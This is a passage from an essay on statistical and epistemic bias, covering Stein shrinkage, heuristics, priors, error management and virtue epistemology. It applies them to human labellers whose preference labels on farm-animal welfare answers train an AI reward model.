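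Pulling scores toward the average makes them more accurate as estimates of what the whole pool would say. It removes noise that differs from pair to pair, but not a distortion that the judges share. If everyone in the pool favours long answers, that error is in the 7 and the 3, and so in the 5 as well. The overall lean also stays the same, because moving every score the same fraction of the way toward the average doesn't change the average.

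### Stein's result

Halving a reading reduces the expected error only if the true value is near zero. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that we can, in one sense, avoid depending on this condition by estimating three or more quantities together. If the readings are independent and have bell-shaped noise of the same known variance, a certain way of pulling them toward a common point lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, explains the result and why it shocked statisticians.

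Stein and a co-author, Willard James, published a simple formula for this in 1961. For $k$ readings with noise variance $\sigma^2$, each estimate is

$$\left(1 - \frac{(k-2)\,\sigma^2}{\text{sum of the squared readings}}\right) \times \text{reading}$$

With ten readings and a noise variance of 4, the top of the fraction is 32. If the squared readings add up to 80, we multiply each reading by 0.6. If they add up to 3,200, we multiply by 0.99 and hardly lean. A single large reading might come from a large true value or a large fluke, but ten readings together give a fair idea of how far the true values lie from zero, so we can use them to set the strength of the pull. In the best case, when all ten true values are zero, the expected total error falls from 40 to 8. The reduction shrinks as the true values move away from zero, but the pull never increases the expected total error.

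In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the method to predict the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season, based on their averages after each had batted 45 times. They moved each player's early average about four-fifths of the way toward the group average of .265, instead of making the obvious prediction that he would go on as he began.

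| Player | First 45 at-bats | Prediction after pulling | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .268 | .263 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

The obvious predictions had a total squared error of 17.56, on a scale where the noise in each player's early average has a variance of about 1. The pulled predictions had a total of 5.01 and were closer for 15 of the 18 players. Three years earlier, the statistician John Tukey had said that such methods would reduce the error by no more than ten percent in practice.

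Clemente was one of the three players whose predictions the pull made worse. Efron and Morris had included him because they wanted a hard case and knew from other seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. When they limited how far the method could move any one player, it predicted .334 for him and the total error fell to about 4.5. A tighter limit gave .351, which was more accurate for him, but the total error rose to about 5.8.

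Efron and Morris also treated a case closer to preference labels, where some questions may get many judges and others only a few. In a survey of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities of El Salvador, one city had 29% more cases than expected from its residents' ages. Because that figure was very imprecise, they reduced the excess to 3.5%. Another city's figure was much more precise, so they reduced its excess only from 21% to 19%. As a result, the city with the highest raw figure no longer ranked first.

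Stein's guarantee holds even when the quantities are unrelated. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, the method pulls that figure down toward the overall average of about 27%. But if we record the 60% that are domestic, the method pulls that figure down instead, which implies that more than 40% are foreign. Either choice reduces the expected total error over all 19 quantities, but only one can move the car estimate in the right direction.

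So the guarantee is not evidence that any particular lean points in the right direction. A company could lump its farm-animal scores together with scores for poems and get the same guarantee about total error. Vassend and colleagues think lumping is clearly right when the true values are close enough together that nearly every individual estimate improves. Otherwise the choice depends on whether we care about total error or the error in each case. A pair about starving hens to make them moult might deserve a far more extreme score than most, and pulling it toward the average would understate it, as it did with Clemente. Statisticians have not settled how to decide which problems are similar enough to lump together.

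Some statisticians reject biased estimators altogether. Vassend and colleagues cite Spanos, who argues that anyone who uses one has given up on finding the true value from the outset. They reply that with limited data any estimator is unlikely to hit the true value exactly, so it is reasonable to prefer one that tends to come closer. In *There's No Such Thing As Unbiased Estimation* (2015), Andrew Gelman doubts that unbiased estimation is possible, since real samples aren't random and real measurements contain errors. Preference labels certainly have this problem, because even a company that records its judges' raw scores has introduced bias by choosing the judges and the pairs.

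### Rules that ignore information

Some psychologists use the same arithmetic to defend mental short cuts that others treat as sources of cognitive bias. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) discuss a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to guess which of two cities has more people. She checks cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, in order of how often each has pointed to the right answer. As soon as a cue favours one city, she chooses that city and ignores the remaining cues.

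Researchers compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together to fit the known cases as closely as possible, on 20 tasks, such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools would have the higher dropout rate. Take-the-best predicted new cases better, although it used an average of 2.4 cues to regression's 7.7 and fitted the known cases less well. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result in advance, and the experienced ones consistently guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten percentage points worse.

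Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute the result to variance. Regression has to estimate how the cues relate to one another, and in a small sample many of those relations arise by chance. In a simpler example, they simulated daily temperatures by generating 30 noisy observations from a cubic curve, then fitted curves of varying flexibility to them. A quadratic curve cannot match a cubic one, but it predicted better than a tenth-degree curve, which can match the cubic but also fits the noise.

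Rules like take-the-best do well when data are few and noisy. They also do well when cues overlap strongly, because the later cues then add little. But in one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's simulations, where the cues were uncorrelated, take-the-best lost to a more elaborate version of itself even though take-the-best had zero bias.

An even split can be a useful shortcut too. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the best way to divide money among investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. A later study of seven investment problems compared equal division with 14 more sophisticated methods that used ten years of data. None consistently earned better returns.

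Critics have disputed both the results and the explanation. Chater and colleagues (2003) compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the city task, and found that take-the-best lost its advantage when the methods were trained on more than 40% of the cities. Brighton replied that they had included the training cities in the test, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best outperformed the other methods at every sample size.

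In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) accept that simple rules can beat regression but deny that they do so because they ignore information. They prove that Bayesian reasoning becomes take-the-best when its starting assumptions are so strong that data can't overturn them. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with almost no starting assumptions. Models between the two extremes did best on all 20 datasets. On a set of house prices, take-the-best beat regression when each learned from 20 cases but lost when each learned from 100.

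Parpart and colleagues conclude that we should give doubtful information less weight instead of throwing it away. Their general argument assumes that the starting assumptions are correct. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, argues that in many real problems nobody can put meaningful probabilities on the possibilities, and that we can then only compare how well the available methods predict. But the intermediate models are also available methods, and they outperformed the short cuts on the short cuts' own test cases, so Parpart and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. In practice, someone still has to decide, before seeing the answers, how strong the assumptions should be.

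Both sides accept that a learner with little data needs strong assumptions, but these are assumptions about method. The take-the-best heuristic doesn't favour northern cities over southern ones, so its success doesn't directly support a lean toward one kind of answer, such as answers that give suffering more weight.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Someone with a gauge can always report the raw reading, but a learner has none to report for a new case, as Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose a program has to learn which of two answers the labellers prefer from three yes-or-no facts: whether the animal is a mammal, whether the user mentions price and whether the user asks about the law. These facts can combine in eight ways, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules for picking an answer for each combination.

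After the program has seen labels for five combinations, eight rules still fit, because each of the three unseen combinations could go either way. For each unseen combination, four of the eight rules pick the higher-weight answer and four pick the other. If the program has no preference among the rules that fit, it can only guess at random, and more labels for the same five combinations wouldn't help. To do better, it has to favour some rules on grounds other than the labels. For instance, it could assume that price makes no difference and copy the answer from a combination it has seen that differs only in price. The eight remaining rules are a countable example of the gap between evidence and conclusion from which Antony starts.

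Mitchell's argument doesn't show which bias a learner should have. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learners are equally accurate on unseen cases when averaged over every possible rule. That average therefore can't be used to choose a bias. If each of the 256 rules is equally likely to be the right one, a program that assumes price is irrelevant will, on average, be right on half the unseen combinations, and so will a program that assumes price always reverses the preference.

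*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies this to scientific practice. Scientists often compare methods by testing them on data they have held back, then use the one that did best. Without an assumption about the world, the theorems give no reason to prefer this policy to using the method that did worst, though it is hard to imagine a scientist who would do that. Wolpert concludes that the usual preference must correspond to an assumption about which patterns the world is likely to contain.

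That assumption is surely a good one. According to the textbook section *7.6 Limitations*, learning is possible because not all functions are equally likely. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) also resist the sceptical reading of the theorems. They point out that many standard methods take the user's assumptions as an input alongside the data. We can then show that such a method does well relative to whatever assumptions it receives, though this doesn't justify the assumptions themselves.

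People usually justify an inductive bias by its past successes. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the preference for biases that have worked before as a further bias, which experience can't supply. Most of us willingly rely on that preference for vision or weather forecasting, where successes are plentiful, but we have no record of successes for value judgements about hens.

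A preference for simple rules is itself a lean. Large neural networks can fit the same training data in many ways, and they appear to favour simple ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that this tendency is a substantive assumption about which models are good and still needs a justification. What counts as simple also depends on the language we use to describe the rules. "Choose the cheaper eggs" is a short rule if the language has a word for price, but a long one if the language can only describe how hens live.

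A reward model trained on pairs about hens and pigs will therefore rely on some bias when it scores pairs about shrimp, though its developers can influence which one.

### Where the benefit ends

More data reduce the benefit of leaning. In the gauge example, where the true value is 2, we could average several readings and then either keep the average or halve it. With one reading, halving cuts the expected squared error from 4 to 2. With three readings, it makes no difference, since both errors are about 1.33. With 100 readings, the plain average has an error of 0.04 and the halved one has an error of 1.01, nearly all of it from bias. A lean that weakens as readings accumulate avoids this harm, but the possible gain is small, since even the best possible pull toward zero would reduce the 0.04 by only about one percent.

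Brighton gives the example of a burglar who committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County while living at one address. One method of finding his home takes the central point of the crime locations, while another calculates the probability that he lives in each part of the map. With all 15 locations, the central point is about 1.5 km from his home and the probability map is almost exactly right. When Brighton gave the methods random selections of fewer than nine locations, the central point was closer on average. Its bias was large, but its estimates varied much less from one selection to another.

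A lean can reduce error even when the assumption behind it is false. The central point was useful although the burglar didn't live there. Pulling the batters' estimates toward .265 helped, though nobody thinks all 18 were really .265 hitters. Take-the-best did well on the city task even though it treats cues as unrelated and some of them were clearly correlated. Pulling the gauge's readings toward zero reduces error equally whether the true value is 3 or −3, so the improvement can't show that the true value is zero.

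We know these leans worked because the researchers could check them against known answers, such as results from the rest of the baseball season. The company has no such answers for the farm-animal pairs, but it could hold back some judges' scores and check whether pulling the remaining scores toward the average better predicts the ones it held back. If it does, the company has a better way of estimating what its judges think, but it could find the same improvement even if all of them were badly wrong about hens.

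## When does a prior justify a lean?

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence in the case at hand. A judge who knows that one kind of answer is usually better can make fewer mistakes by leaning towards it. How far she should lean depends on how good her evidence is in each case.

Suppose she compares 1,000 pairs of answers, A and B, and A is better in 800 of them. Her impression of which answer is better is right 70% of the time, whether that is A or B.

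| | Impression favours A | Impression favours B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| B is better | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

When her impression favours B, A is still the better answer in 240 cases out of 380, or 63%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure without the table:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{impression})}{P(B \mid \text{impression})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{impression} \mid A)}{P(\text{impression} \mid B)}$$

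The odds that A is better start at 80 to 20, or 4. An impression favouring B occurs 30% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better, so the last fraction, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 3/7. Multiplying 4 by 3/7 gives odds of 12 to 7, or 63%. An impression favouring A raises the odds to 28 to 3, or 90%.

If she has to pick one answer for each pair, she will be right most often by always picking A, even when B looks better to her. She will then be right in 800 pairs, compared with 700 if she follows her impressions. All 200 of her mistakes will be picking A when B is better, so she will pick A 200 times too often. Picking A only 800 times would make her less accurate. For example, if she picked A whenever her impression favoured it, and also in a random 180 of the other 380 pairs, she would be right only about 747 times.

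Always picking A beats following her impressions only if A is better more often than her impressions are right. If A were better in 600 pairs, she would be right 600 times by always picking A and 700 times by following her impressions. If A were better in 800 pairs but her impressions were right 85% of the time, she should still follow them.

### A calibrated judge can look biased

Suppose the company lets her report her confidence instead. She says she is 90% sure that A is better when her impression favours A, and 63% sure that A is better when her impression favours B. She is calibrated, because A is better in 90% of the first group of pairs and 63% of the second.

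No other way of turning the judge's impressions into probabilities would have a lower average squared error across all the pairs. She can still seem unable to see B's merits if a critic with an answer key looks only at the 200 pairs in which B is better. In 60 of those pairs she gave A a 90% chance of being better, and in the other 140 she gave it 63%, for an average of about 71%.

The critic is testing for statistical bias, which means checking whether the judgements in cases with the same true answer average out to that answer. Calibration requires instead that, across the cases where the judge reports a given confidence, the truth averages out to that confidence. If the truth counts as 100% when A is better and 0% when B is, the judge could satisfy the critic only by reporting 175% confidence in A when her impression favoured A and −75% when it favoured B. Those impossible figures average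 100% where A is better and 0% where B is.

Gelman (2018) attributes the problem with unbiased estimates to the requirement that they be right on average for every possible truth, however unlikely. But he thinks bias still matters at reasonable values of the truth. The critic's complaint concerns a realistic case, since B is better in a fifth of the pairs. The judge's policy leads to worse judgements on those pairs.

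Czyz works through an example of Gelman's in which someone predicts a woman's height from her mother's. Both generations average 160 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm and a correlation of 0.5. If the mother is 170 cm tall, the best prediction for her daughter is 165 cm. But women who are 180 cm tall have mothers who average 170 cm, so the predictions for these women average 165 cm, which is 15 cm too low. An unbiased predictor would have to double the mother's distance from the average and predict 180 cm for the daughter of a 170 cm woman. Its typical error would be about 17 cm, compared with 9 cm for the calibrated prediction and 10 cm for guessing 160 cm every time.

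Psychologists have met the same puzzle. Research on how people revise their opinions generally found them underconfident, while research on calibration found them overconfident. Erev and colleagues (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same judgements. People looked underconfident when the researchers sorted cases by objective probability, and overconfident when they sorted them by the judgement. Random error in the judgements can produce both patterns. Anyone who reports a bias in judgement should therefore say how they sorted the cases.

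Under mild conditions, a judge who is both unbiased and calibrated must match the truth with probability one. In *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, Consonni and Veronese require the prior to be proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one, and the quantity being judged either to have a finite average or never to be negative. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, reach the corresponding result for squared error. If an estimate is both unbiased and the best possible given the prior, its expected squared error is zero.

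A short argument shows why. Call the judgement $J$ and the truth $T$, and write $E$ for an average over all cases. If we group the cases by judgement, calibration lets us replace $T$ with $J$ in the product $JT$, so $E[JT] = E[J^2]$. If we group them by truth, unbiasedness lets us replace $J$ with $T$, so $E[JT] = E[T^2]$. Then

$$E[(J-T)^2] = E[J^2] - 2E[JT] + E[T^2] = 0$$

This version assumes that $E[J^2]$ and $E[T^2]$ are finite, as they are on any scale with end points. The result can fail under an improper prior. Someone who thought every number from minus infinity to infinity equally likely could report a gauge's raw reading and pass both tests. But a judge who scores answers from −10 to 10 and treats every score as equally likely has a proper prior, so the result applies to her.

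Noorbaloochi and Meeden also show that the best estimate given a prior approaches an unbiased one as evidence accumulates. If the judge had five independent impressions of each pair instead of one, its average confidence in A when B is better would fall from 71% to 44%. A prior of 80% could not explain an average that stayed at 71% after hundreds of independent impressions.

### Leans from base rates and leans from costs

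A judge may also lean because one mistake is worse than the other. Signal detection theory, which describes how to decide from noisy evidence whether something is present, covers both reasons. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, use the example of judging from a scowl whether someone is angry. Some people scowl when they are only concentrating, so the observer needs a cutoff for how much scowling counts as anger. She has reason to raise the cutoff if anger is rare or if wrongly treating people as angry has bad consequences.

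In Lynn and Barrett's simulations, half the faces were angry at first and the stakes were equal. An observer who set her cutoff for calling a face angry midway between the typical angry face and the typical calm one was right 84% of the time. Lynn and Barrett then made anger rarer in one simulation and penalized false alarms more heavily in another. The best cutoff rose by about 0.4 standard deviations in both.

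| Reason for the higher cutoff | Accuracy at the midpoint | Accuracy at the higher cutoff | Average points at the midpoint | Average points at the higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of faces are angry | 84% | 86% | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| A false alarm costs 15 points and a miss costs 1 | 84% | 82% | 7.1 | 7.5 |

Both leans earn the observer more points, but only the base-rate lean makes her right more often. Both should shrink as she gets better at telling the faces apart. If her sensitivity doubles, she should move her cutoff only half as far from the midpoint.

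According to error management theory, people evolved to lean toward the less harmful error. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, compare these leans to fire alarms. Engineers make alarms oversensitive, accepting more mistakes overall, because a missed fire is far worse than a false alarm. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle.

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, put base rates and costs into one formula. A walker sees something in the grass that could be a snake or a stick. To keep his expected costs down, he should treat it as a snake when

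$$\frac{P(\text{what he sees} \mid \text{snake})}{P(\text{what he sees} \mid \text{stick})} > \frac{P(\text{stick})}{P(\text{snake})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

In their example there are nine sticks for every snake. If missing a snake is as bad as jumping at a stick, the right-hand side is 9, and he should jump only if the evidence for a snake is strong. If missing a snake is 50 times as bad, the right-hand side is 0.18, and he should jump even when a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like what he sees.

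Haselton and Nettle call any threshold other than 1 a bias. Their definition covers both the base-rate factor, which makes the walker more accurate, and the factor for how bad each error is, which usually makes him less accurate. If a miss were exactly nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors would cancel and he would be unbiased by their definition, although he would have two reasons to lean, in opposite directions.

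A very inaccurate policy can be the best one when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that in the 1,000 pairs, wrongly picking B does one unit of harm, while wrongly picking A does one, two or ten.

| Policy | Pairs right | Total cost if wrongly picking A costs 1 | If it costs 2 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick A | 800 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Follow impressions | 700 | 300 | 360 | 840 |
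| Always pick B | 200 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

At a cost of ten, the cheapest policy is wrong four times out of five.

### Do unequal costs justify inaccurate beliefs?

Haselton and Buss applied their theory to courtship. They reasoned that being deserted with a child harmed ancestral women more than underestimating a sincere man did, and predicted that women today would therefore underestimate men's commitment. They asked 113 male and 104 female students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, statements such as that men tend to fear long-term commitment. Women's ratings of men's reluctance to commit averaged 4.52, and men's ratings of their own sex averaged 3.96.

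The result fits the prediction, but Haselton and Buss acknowledge that intentions can't be measured directly. Their baseline here was men's judgements of men's intentions, so the women may have been too suspicious, or the men may have judged their own sex too favourably.

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) raises a deeper objection. When one error is worse than the other, caution is called for, but a person can act cautiously while believing exactly what the evidence supports. In the paper's hypothetical example, George Clooney knows that 2% of women would welcome an approach from him, and he minds missing an opportunity so much that a 1% chance is enough for him to try. He approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98% of the time, even though his beliefs about his chances are correct.

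Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction by defining "adopting a belief" as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. They cite experiments in which people judged approaching sounds to be closer than they were, and explain that it is safer to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and start preparing early. A distorted belief could help only if something made accurate ones unavailable, such as the demands of the brain circuitry they would need. That may be so, but the fact that one error does more harm than the other isn't enough to show it.

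An experiment can fail to reveal participants' beliefs even when both kinds of error are equally bad for them. In a study by Wilke and Barrett, participants guessed whether the next item in a sequence would be a hit, with equal pay for either kind of correct guess. They guessed as though hits came in streaks, although the sequences were like coin tosses. McKay and Efferson point out that every guessing strategy earned the same on average, so people who knew there were no streaks to predict had no reason to guess differently.

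A labeller who keeps picking the answer that gives more weight to animal suffering may believe that answer is usually better. Or she may be unsure, and think that neglecting real suffering is worse than worrying about suffering that isn't there. Her caution could be wise, but a company that treats her labels as her beliefs will overestimate how often she thinks the answer she picked is better. The company could ask her separately how confident she is and how bad each mistake would be.

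The company also has to say what "better" means. If the better answer is the one that most accurately describes what hens go through, caution makes her labels less accurate. If it is the best thing to tell a user when nobody is sure what hens go through, then which answer is better depends partly on how bad each possible error would be, so a cautious lean can track the truth.

### Where could a prior about values come from?

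Lynn and Barrett could set the share of angry faces because they built the simulation, and a doctor can look up how common a disease is. A labeller has no such record of how often it is right to give more weight to suffering.

If "better" means better by a population's considered preferences, the company can estimate how often the higher-weight answer is better. It could draw 100 of its pairs at random and have a representative group study each pair for an afternoon. If the group preferred the higher-weight answer in 80 of them, the rate across all the pairs would probably lie between 72% and 88%. Because the low end of that range is slightly above 70%, this would be just enough to justify always picking the higher-weight answer over relying on impressions that are right 70% of the time. The company could also use these pairs to check how often the labellers' quick impressions agreed with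 the group's considered view.

If "better" refers to facts independent of anyone's attitudes, a survey can't settle the prior, so it has to come from argument. Someone might reason that animal pain matters, that people tend to overlook it when shopping, and that an answer is usually worse for leaving out something that matters. This is a reason to lean towards the answer that gives animal pain more weight, but it is hard to see how the argument could support a prior of 80% rather than 60%. If impressions are right 70% of the time, an impression against that answer should be followed when the prior is 60% and overridden when it is 80%.

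Another argument appeals to history. Societies have often given too little weight to the interests of slaves, foreigners and women, so perhaps we are doing the same to animals. But we need our present values to count those cases as mistakes. The list is also selective, since societies have given things such as family honour far more weight than many of us now think they deserved. The argument has some force for someone who already accepts its examples, but we can't use it to work out how large the lean should be.

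A prior also has to fit the pairs it is applied to, because the share of pairs in which the higher-weight answer is better depends on how the company picked the pairs. A prior based on serious questions about farming would be far too high for questions about how long to boil an egg, where a paragraph on animal welfare is usually out of place.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule assumes that the prior and the new evidence are separate. Suppose the judge's sense that a pair slightly favours A already includes her knowledge that A is usually better, and puts the probability that A is better at 63%. If she treats that 63% as new evidence and multiplies its odds by the prior odds of 4, she counts the prior twice and gets 87%. This mistake is easy to make about values, because a labeller can't readily separate how an answer about hens strikes her from what she thinks about animals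 in general.

A panel can make the mistake on a larger scale. A policy that makes each judge as accurate as possible can make the panel less accurate. Suppose five judges read a pair independently, and B looks better to all five. Each knows that A is usually better, calculates that A still has a 63% chance of being better, and votes for A. But their five impressions together leave A only about a 5% chance. If the judges reported their raw impressions and the company applied the prior once, it would choose B. Over many pairs, this procedure would be right 88% of the time, compared with 80% when each judge applies the prior.

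The company would have the same problem if it derived a prior from its labels and then used that prior to correct them. If the labellers all favoured long answers, the prior would too, and the correction would strengthen the distortion.

### When a prior hides the exceptions

The judge who always picks A is wrong about all 200 pairs in which B is better. McKay and Efferson describe an airport guard with the same problem. He must decide whether to give extra screening to passengers whose clothes suggest that they are Muslim. He estimates that 99% of terrorists and 20% of peaceful travellers dress that way. Even if one traveller in ten were a terrorist, which is a wild overestimate, a passenger dressed this way would still be more likely to be peaceful. The guard will therefore make the fewest mistakes by screening nobody. McKay and Efferson call this rule "completely worthless" because it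 never distinguishes terrorists from anyone else. Whether screening people by their clothes would be fair is a separate question.

The judge with 1,000 pairs gets 800 right by always picking A, so her labels are not worthless. But they could not teach a reward model which pairs are exceptions, and her impressions contained some information about that. If she recorded her impressions, a second independent one favouring B, after a first that also favoured B, would cut the probability of A from 63% to 42%, and she should then choose B. She could also note how strong each impression is. If one in five were clear enough to be right 90% of the time, and the rest were right 65% of the time, she could follow the clear ones and pick A otherwise. She would then get 820 pairs right, including 36 of the 200 exceptions.

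A prior of 100% on A rules out exceptions, because it sets the odds on B at zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A judge who was never dogmatic can still reach this prior if she always picks A and later works out the base rate from her own verdicts, since she will count A as better in 1,000 pairs out of 1,000. To keep her estimate accurate, she needs to judge a random sample of pairs at length and look most closely at those where B seemed better.

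## Can a lean be an intellectual virtue?

A judge who always picks the kind of answer that is usually better can make fewer mistakes than one who follows her impressions. But the first judge could do this without reading the answers, and few people would call that good judgement. Virtue epistemology, a family of theories of knowledge, can explain this reaction. Virtue epistemologists evaluate a belief by the qualities of the person who holds it, much as we might evaluate an action by whether it came from kindness or spite. On the more plausible versions, a lean can be part of an intellectual virtue if it comes from an ability to tell which cases call for it.

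### Reliable faculties and good character

Virtue reliabilists count any stable quality that reliably leads a person to the truth as an intellectual virtue, including good eyesight and memory. Ernest Sosa, who brought the idea into contemporary epistemology in 1980, recognised that no such quality works everywhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, he defines a virtue relative to an environment, a set of conditions and a field of questions. Someone has the virtue if her inner nature would make her mostly right about those questions in that environment and under those conditions. For example, good eyesight is a virtue for finding a hen in daylight but not bacteria.

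Sosa also wants people to be right because of their abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes his comparison with archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill and apt if it hits because of the skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief. John Greco, another reliabilist, similarly holds that a person knows something when her abilities are a salient part of why she got it right.

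Responsibilists think of intellectual virtues as character traits, such as open-mindedness, carefulness and courage. Linda Zagzebski argues that a virtue requires both a good motive and success. In her view, an open-minded person wants the truth, so she tries to consider other people's views on their merits, and she reliably succeeds.

James Montmarquet, also a responsibilist, doesn't think virtue depends on reaching the truth. He points out that Ptolemy and Einstein were more or less equally virtuous as inquirers but not equally successful. If we learned that a demon had been leading careful inquirers astray, we wouldn't start to think of Galileo as a bad inquirer. So on Montmarquet's view, a lean can come from intellectual virtue and still be a distortion.

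The Internet Encyclopedia entry argues that knowledge doesn't always require the responsibilists' virtues. When the lights go out, someone working late knows at once that the room is dark, whatever her character. But the entry adds that reaching the truth on subjects such as history, science and morality often depends on character as well as on working faculties. Judging answers about farm animals is surely such a case, so a good judge of them needs both working faculties and the responsibilists' virtues.

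### A compassionate judge

Suppose that one labeller, Ruth, notices suffering that her colleagues overlook. When an answer about egg prices mentions in passing that farmers trim chicks' beaks, she considers what that does to the chicks. Another labeller, Sam, is merely soft-hearted and always picks the answer that gives suffering more weight. Ruth picks that answer in 90% of the pairs where it is better and, by mistake, in 20% of the pairs where it is worse.

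| | Sam picks the higher-weight answer | Sam's correct labels | Ruth picks the higher-weight answer | Ruth's correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is better in 850 of 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | 850 | 795 | 885 |
| It is better in 500 of 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | 500 | 550 | 850 |

Both lean heavily in the first batch and are mostly right. Ruth is still mostly right in the second batch, where her lean nearly disappears.

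Sosa's definition doesn't clearly support saying that Ruth has a virtue and Sam doesn't, because Sam too has a disposition that makes him mostly right on the first batch. We could turn almost any habit into a virtue by describing the environment narrowly enough. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who is open-minded only towards friends and only while in a good mood. Zagzebski prefers to describe traits broadly and thinks that psychologists should help to settle how broadly. If we judge Sam over the range of questions a chat assistant might receive, he doesn't have the virtue.

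Ruth's accuracy also depends on her environment. She may recognise distress in pigs because they squeal, but shrimp give her no such sign. On pairs about shrimp, she might do no better than chance while feeling just as confident. Similarly, a simple rule that works on small samples can fail when conditions change.

She also has to be right because of her ability. In a well-known thought experiment, a man called Henry points out a barn to his son without realising that almost every other "barn" in the area is a fake. His eyesight is good and he is right, but he could easily have been wrong. Ruth would be in a similar position if most of the company's batches contained invented stories of cruelty that she couldn't tell from real ones, and she happened to receive the one honest batch. Philosophers disagree about whether Henry knows that he is looking at a barn, and in experiments most non-philosophers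 say that he does. Even if Ruth's labels for the honest batch count as knowledge, the company shouldn't expect her to do as well on the next one.

Most of what Ruth knows about hens comes from other people. Jennifer Lackey thinks such cases are a problem for the idea that people deserve credit for what they know. A visitor to Chicago who gets directions from a stranger may know where the Sears Tower is, but the stranger deserves most of the credit. Sosa replies that the visitor deserves part of it, as a quarterback deserves part of the credit for a touchdown pass that also depends on his team's competence. Ruth could share the credit with the vets whose reports she has read, provided she can tell a good report from an egg producer's brochure.

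A belief can become true because someone holds it. Puddifoot, in *Bias doesn't always undermine truth*, describes a young woman who wants to think she is as likely as anyone to become a leading scientist. She concentrates on famous women in science and ignores the statistics about barriers. Her confidence may help her to succeed, but that wouldn't show that she was good at assessing her chances. A lean could work the same way if "better" means better by a population's considered preferences. An assistant trained on Sam's labels might persuade its users to care more about hens. His lean would then match their preferences, but it wouldn't be tracking them, because it came before they changed.

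Finally, a virtuous judge has to be open to correction. Montmarquet asks for a willingness to learn from others and a "lively sense of one's own fallibility". Ruth meets this requirement if evidence that a practice is painless would change her labels, and if she takes seriously a colleague who tells her that the user only wanted a recipe. Her compassion can't make her open to correction, and it may even make the colleague's point harder to accept, because agreeing with him could feel like abandoning the hens.

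### Seeing reasons that others miss

The case for treating Ruth's compassion as an ability and not just a feeling comes from moral philosophy. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) argues that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, which McDowell describes as a sort of perception. She and an unkind person may both know that a friend is in trouble, but she sees this as the fact that matters and so leaves a pleasant party to talk to him.

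McDowell distinguishes kindness from a tendency to be gentle. Sometimes an action will upset one person, but the important fact is that someone else has a right to it. A merely gentle person would do the wrong thing, so a kind person must also be sensitive to rights. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others. Sam's tendency is like gentleness. If a farmer asks how to appeal against a fine, Sam will prefer an answer about the suffering of the farmer's hens to one that explains the appeal. Ruth will make the same mistake if she has compassion but no sense of what the farmer is entitled to.

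If McDowell is right, the company can't replace Ruth with a written rule. He argues that however carefully we write down our moral outlook as rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Two people who share all the rules may still disagree about a case, and one may end up saying "You simply aren't seeing it." McDowell holds that the other person may still be missing something that is there to be seen.

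A sceptic will reply that perception reflects how the world is, whereas compassion reflects only the person who feels it. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone taught to add 2 each time writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is still doing the same thing. According to McDowell, no inner mechanism guarantees that we won't do this too. We rely on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and we don't doubt arithmetic on that account. So moral judgement can also be objective even though it depends on shared human responses.

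This seems a good reply to someone who thinks only provable judgements can be correct. It helps less with judgements about farm animals. Nearly everyone continues the series with 1,002, but people respond very differently to a hen in a cage, and we can't tell from McDowell's argument whose response is perceptive.

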